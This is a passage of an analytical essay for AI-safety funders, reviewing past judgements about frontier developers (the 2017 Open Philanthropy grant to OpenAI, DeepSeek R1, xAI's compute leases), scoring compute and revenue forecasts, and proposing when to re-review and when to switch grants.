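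The fairest way to assess a past judgement is to read documents written at the time. In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be an extraordinarily important organisation. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, not from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and good basic research.

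The prediction about OpenAI's importance was right, but the expectation of influence was less accurate. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. His conditions for returning included removing the original board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports, citing testimony in the suit, that OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in 2024.

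The trial in Musk's lawsuit is weak evidence about whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. Musk owns a competitor, and his lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

These events don't prove that the grant was a mistake. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect, and most bets of that kind fail even when they are worth making. Board discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell what Karnofsky changed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that OpenAI was more interested in AI risks than whatever company would have existed in its place, though he called its overall effect highly debatable. Defenders of the grant add that OpenAI would have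 existed without it and would probably have raised its next funding round sooner. Critics think the money, or the endorsement, helped OpenAI speed up the race.

Some weaknesses were visible in 2017. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then Open Philanthropy was really giving its public support in exchange for the seat. In hindsight, the money looks more important to OpenAI than that. Musk had pledged $1 billion but conceded under oath that he gave roughly $38 million, according to an Ars Technica report relayed by longform.social. Open Philanthropy's grant was about four-fifths of the amount Musk gave.

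Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These relationships gave it unusually good information but made a detached assessment harder.

It did plan yearly reviews, and one of its questions was whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. But it did not publish a probability that this would happen, a decision that a board member ought to be able to change, or an event that should end the arrangement. In the previous section's terms, it judged $P$ well but did not state $q$. A better record could have named the creation of a profit-making arm as a reason to reconsider, which would have prompted a review in 2019.

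### DeepSeek in January 2025

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, losing nearly $600 billion of market value. Much of what alarmed investors had been public for weeks or months. DeepSeek had started a price war among Chinese developers with its V2 model in May 2024. In November it released a preview of its reasoning model and claimed results comparable to OpenAI's o1-preview. In late December it published V3, the base model for R1, with a technical report that gave V3's training cost.

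Observers who watched only revenue, or only American companies, had little reason to notice any of this. The European Union's compute threshold for systemic risk would have missed DeepSeek-V3 too. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

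The cost figure caused the worst misunderstanding. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still compared it with American companies' entire budgets. If DeepSeek spent the same share of its research compute on final runs as OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai (10% to 23%), its research compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. This rough estimate excludes salaries and any work on other models, but it is a fairer number to compare with a rival's research budget.

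Investors who expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips were wrong, at least over the next year and a half. Epoch AI estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, and that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money, which weakens the conclusion others drew that American limits on chip exports had failed.

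Dismissing R1 as a copy was also a mistake. DeepSeek had published enough of its method for others to test, and within days researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle, using a small model and about $30 of compute. This showed that reinforcement learning for reasoning could spread quickly among developers. An analyst should therefore have shortened the expected capability lag for open-weight developers as a group, and made a much smaller upward revision to their estimate of DeepSeek's chance of being first.

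### xAI's change of role

xAI, founded in 2023, got close to the frontier in about two years by buying chips and installing them very quickly. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored almost exactly as high on the ECI as a model OpenAI had released three months earlier. An analyst who had scored xAI low for its short history would have been wrong, and its compute would have been a better predictor of its progress.

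xAI's compute became harder to interpret in 2026. xAI merged with SpaceX in February, and in May SpaceX leased Anthropic part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, one of its two main data centres. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e. The lease did not change who owns the chips, but counting Colossus 1 as Anthropic's in Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 cuts SpaceXAI's share of the five American developers' compute from 10% to about 5% and raises Anthropic's from 19% to 24%.

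Those shares probably overstate what SpaceXAI gave up. Colossus 1 has several kinds of chip, which makes it inefficient for large training runs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In such runs the faster chips often have to wait for the slower ones. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble with delays when it connected the site to its other data centres. Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly to serve customers, and neither problem matters as much for that. But extra chips for customers can free other chips for research, so Anthropic's chance of being first may still have risen.

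Colossus 1 and the chips that SpaceX rents to Google total about 580,000 H100e, nearly as much as SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026; a REIT is a company that owns and rents out property) suggests three motives for the deals: SpaceX's upcoming share sale, a shortage of compute, and an advantage in building data centres. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* takes the Anthropic deal as a sign that Grok alone couldn't justify the cost of Colossus 1.

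Taking SpaceXAI off the list of frontier developers would be premature, because Musk says Colossus 2 is training the next Grok, and Epoch AI reports a plan to expand that site to about 1.4 million H100e. The better response is to record owned, leased and research compute separately, and to add SpaceX to the list of suppliers. Anthropic may also give the capacity back, since it can leave the deal on three months' notice. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' filings, puts the minimum payments at $42.5 billion, based on SpaceX's filing, and the maximum at $84.5 billion, based on Anthropic's. An analyst can't infer from either total how many chips Anthropic will be using in a year.

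### Two forecasts to score

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimated how much compute each developer would have. Some of the projections can now be checked against later estimates and accounts.

| Quantity | Dean's figure | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, of which 12 to 16 million were running |
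| Leading developer's share, July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | OpenAI had 10% to 15% of running compute at the end of 2025 |
| Leading developer's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.07 billion (OpenAI) |
| Compute that xAI added in 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | About 430,000 H100e |

The leader's share looks slightly low, but Dean counted all the chips available, and OpenAI had about 8.7% of all chips sold. The forecast for xAI was three times too high. Dean based it on xAI's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers that year. He also assumed that xAI would keep using all the compute it owned, which stopped being true in May 2026.

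Epoch AI thanks Dean for comments on its analysis, so the forecast and the check on it aren't fully independent. The boldest projections, such as a leader with 15% to 20% of the world's compute, are for the end of 2027. Good results for 2025 are a reason to take Dean's method for the industry total seriously, but they provide very little evidence about *AI 2027*'s claims about what the systems will be able to do.

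In the second forecast, from February 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated the revenue growth of the two leading companies, 10-fold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI. On those trends, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion of annualised revenue, with a 90% interval for the date from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic's growth seemed to have slowed to 7-fold a year since July 2025, and at that rate it would catch up in December. Both companies expected slower growth than the main trend implied. A reader who commented on Epoch AI's newsletter thought Anthropic would be lucky to catch up by the end of the year.

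Anthropic's revenue probably caught up with OpenAI's by early April. Anthropic reported more than $30 billion at that time, while OpenAI had passed $25 billion at the end of February. Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, judged that Anthropic was likely ahead even after allowing for accounting differences. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached $65 billion, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

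*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This difference could shift the April date, when the two companies' figures were close. To reverse their order in the summer, it would have to account for 38% of Anthropic's figure.

The forecast deserves a fairly good score. The crossing fell inside the interval, though a 14-month interval is wide enough to make that likely, and the central date was about four months too late. Adjusting for a recent slowdown made the forecast less accurate. Epoch AI found the model with the slowdown seven times as likely as the simpler one, given the data so far, but a past slowdown may not last.

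An error in a revenue figure can also spread to later estimates. In the autumn, investors applied OpenAI's reported growth of 70% to the $40 billion figure and got about $70 billion. The true figure for September was roughly $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The investors had assumed that OpenAI calculated annualised revenue the same way as Anthropic, but it used a different method. An analyst who had recorded the definition beside the number would have had a reason to check it before applying the growth rate.

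### What should trigger a review

Some events in these cases should have reopened a judgement at once, without waiting for the review date.

| Event | What to estimate again | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Large compute contract | Both parties' compute, and the supplier's influence | Delivery dates, notice periods, and whether the chips will serve customers or research |
| Departure of senior staff | The developer's conduct and responsiveness | Whether several left together, and where they went |
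| Published method that others replicate | Capability lags for all developers | Whether the gain holds at more than one scale |
| Change of control | Who can stop a release | Votes, board seats, and whether old commitments still apply |
| Pause | Conduct and expected dates | Which work stopped, for how long, and who decided |
| New law | Conduct of every developer it covers | Start date, thresholds and later amendments |

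When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, both OpenAI and the list of developers needed review. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a reason to review its conduct, but changing its expected dates by much would have been a mistake, because the company was back near the top of the ECI within months.

Each trigger needs a minimum size, or reviews will take up all the analyst's time. For example, a contract might count only if it changes a developer's compute by at least a fifth. Colossus 1 passes, as it equalled a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 and nearly half of SpaceXAI's. The trigger should start a review without deciding its result. Dean's figure for xAI would have been much more accurate if he had waited for delivered chips instead of relying on announced spending.

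Reviews also need regular dates, because some inputs go stale without any single event. An estimate is out of date once the quantity has probably changed by more than the estimate's own margin of error. For something that grows by a factor $g$ a year, with an estimate that could be wrong by a factor $k$, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's compute could be too high by a factor of about 1.4. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by that factor in about three months. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's changes much more slowly. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold and Anthropic's 5.7-fold, so the ratio changed by a factor of only 1.27. At that rate it takes well over a year to change by a factor of 1.4, unless a contract like the one for Colossus 1 changes it suddenly. A ranking based on shares of compute therefore needs updating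 less often than a table of chip counts.

| Input | Check at least every | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which developer leads in capability | 2 months | The median lead has been about seven weeks |
| Revenue | 3 months | Anthropic's roughly doubled every three months in 2026 |
| Total compute | 3 months | It grows about fourfold a year |
| Capability lag | 6 months | New releases and tests can change it |
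| Safety policies and testing | 6 months | Developers often rewrite their policies |
| Control of the company | 12 months | It seldom changes without an announcement |
| Responsiveness | 12 months | It takes time to see whether advice changes a decision |
| Tractability of safety research | 12 months | Automated research is changing what money can buy |

The first three intervals are based on measured rates of change. The others are judgements, and an analyst who finds that an input rarely changes between reviews should check it less often.

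### Revising estimates without abandoning the work

Frequent checks can make decisions worse if the funder acts on every one. In October 2026, investors saw Anthropic's growth slow and cut their forecasts for its year-end annualised revenue to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* reports that annualised revenue had already reached $81 billion by 31 October. A funder who had moved money because of the lower forecast would soon have had to consider moving it back.

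Switching targets is also expensive. Advisers need time to earn trust, and a research team that loses its grant may break up before it finishes anything. Suppose a programme has $T$ months left and a new one would take $d$ months to become useful. If both then produce benefits at a steady rate, switching pays only if the new target is better by a factor of more than

$$\frac{T}{T-d}$$

With a year left and six months of preparation, the new target has to be twice as good to justify switching. With five years left, it needs to be only 11% better. In the previous section's example, even if the chance that advice would change the close second fell from 20% to 10%, monitoring research would be only 1.6 times as good. A funder halfway through a two-year programme has a year left, so they should normally finish it and use the new estimate to decide on the next grant.

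The calculation assumes steady benefits, but influence over a company is often less regular. A board member may change nothing for years and then cast a deciding vote in a crisis. Some critics of the OpenAI grant think the greater mistake was giving up the board seat before 2023. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that a relationship has failed, particularly if no important decisions came up.

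The opposite danger is that people stay because they have friends at the company or don't want to admit that years of work achieved little. The previous section's advice to seek out someone with the opposite interest applies here too, and the reviewer should not depend on the relationship with the company. The funder can also write down a few conditions that would end the programme whatever it has cost so far, such as the company refusing promised access or the departure of the only official who could act on the advice.

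A commitment can fix some things for longer than others. A funder could promise a team of advisers five years of salaries but decide each year which developer they should concentrate on. The five-year promise would let the advisers build expertise and contacts across several developers.
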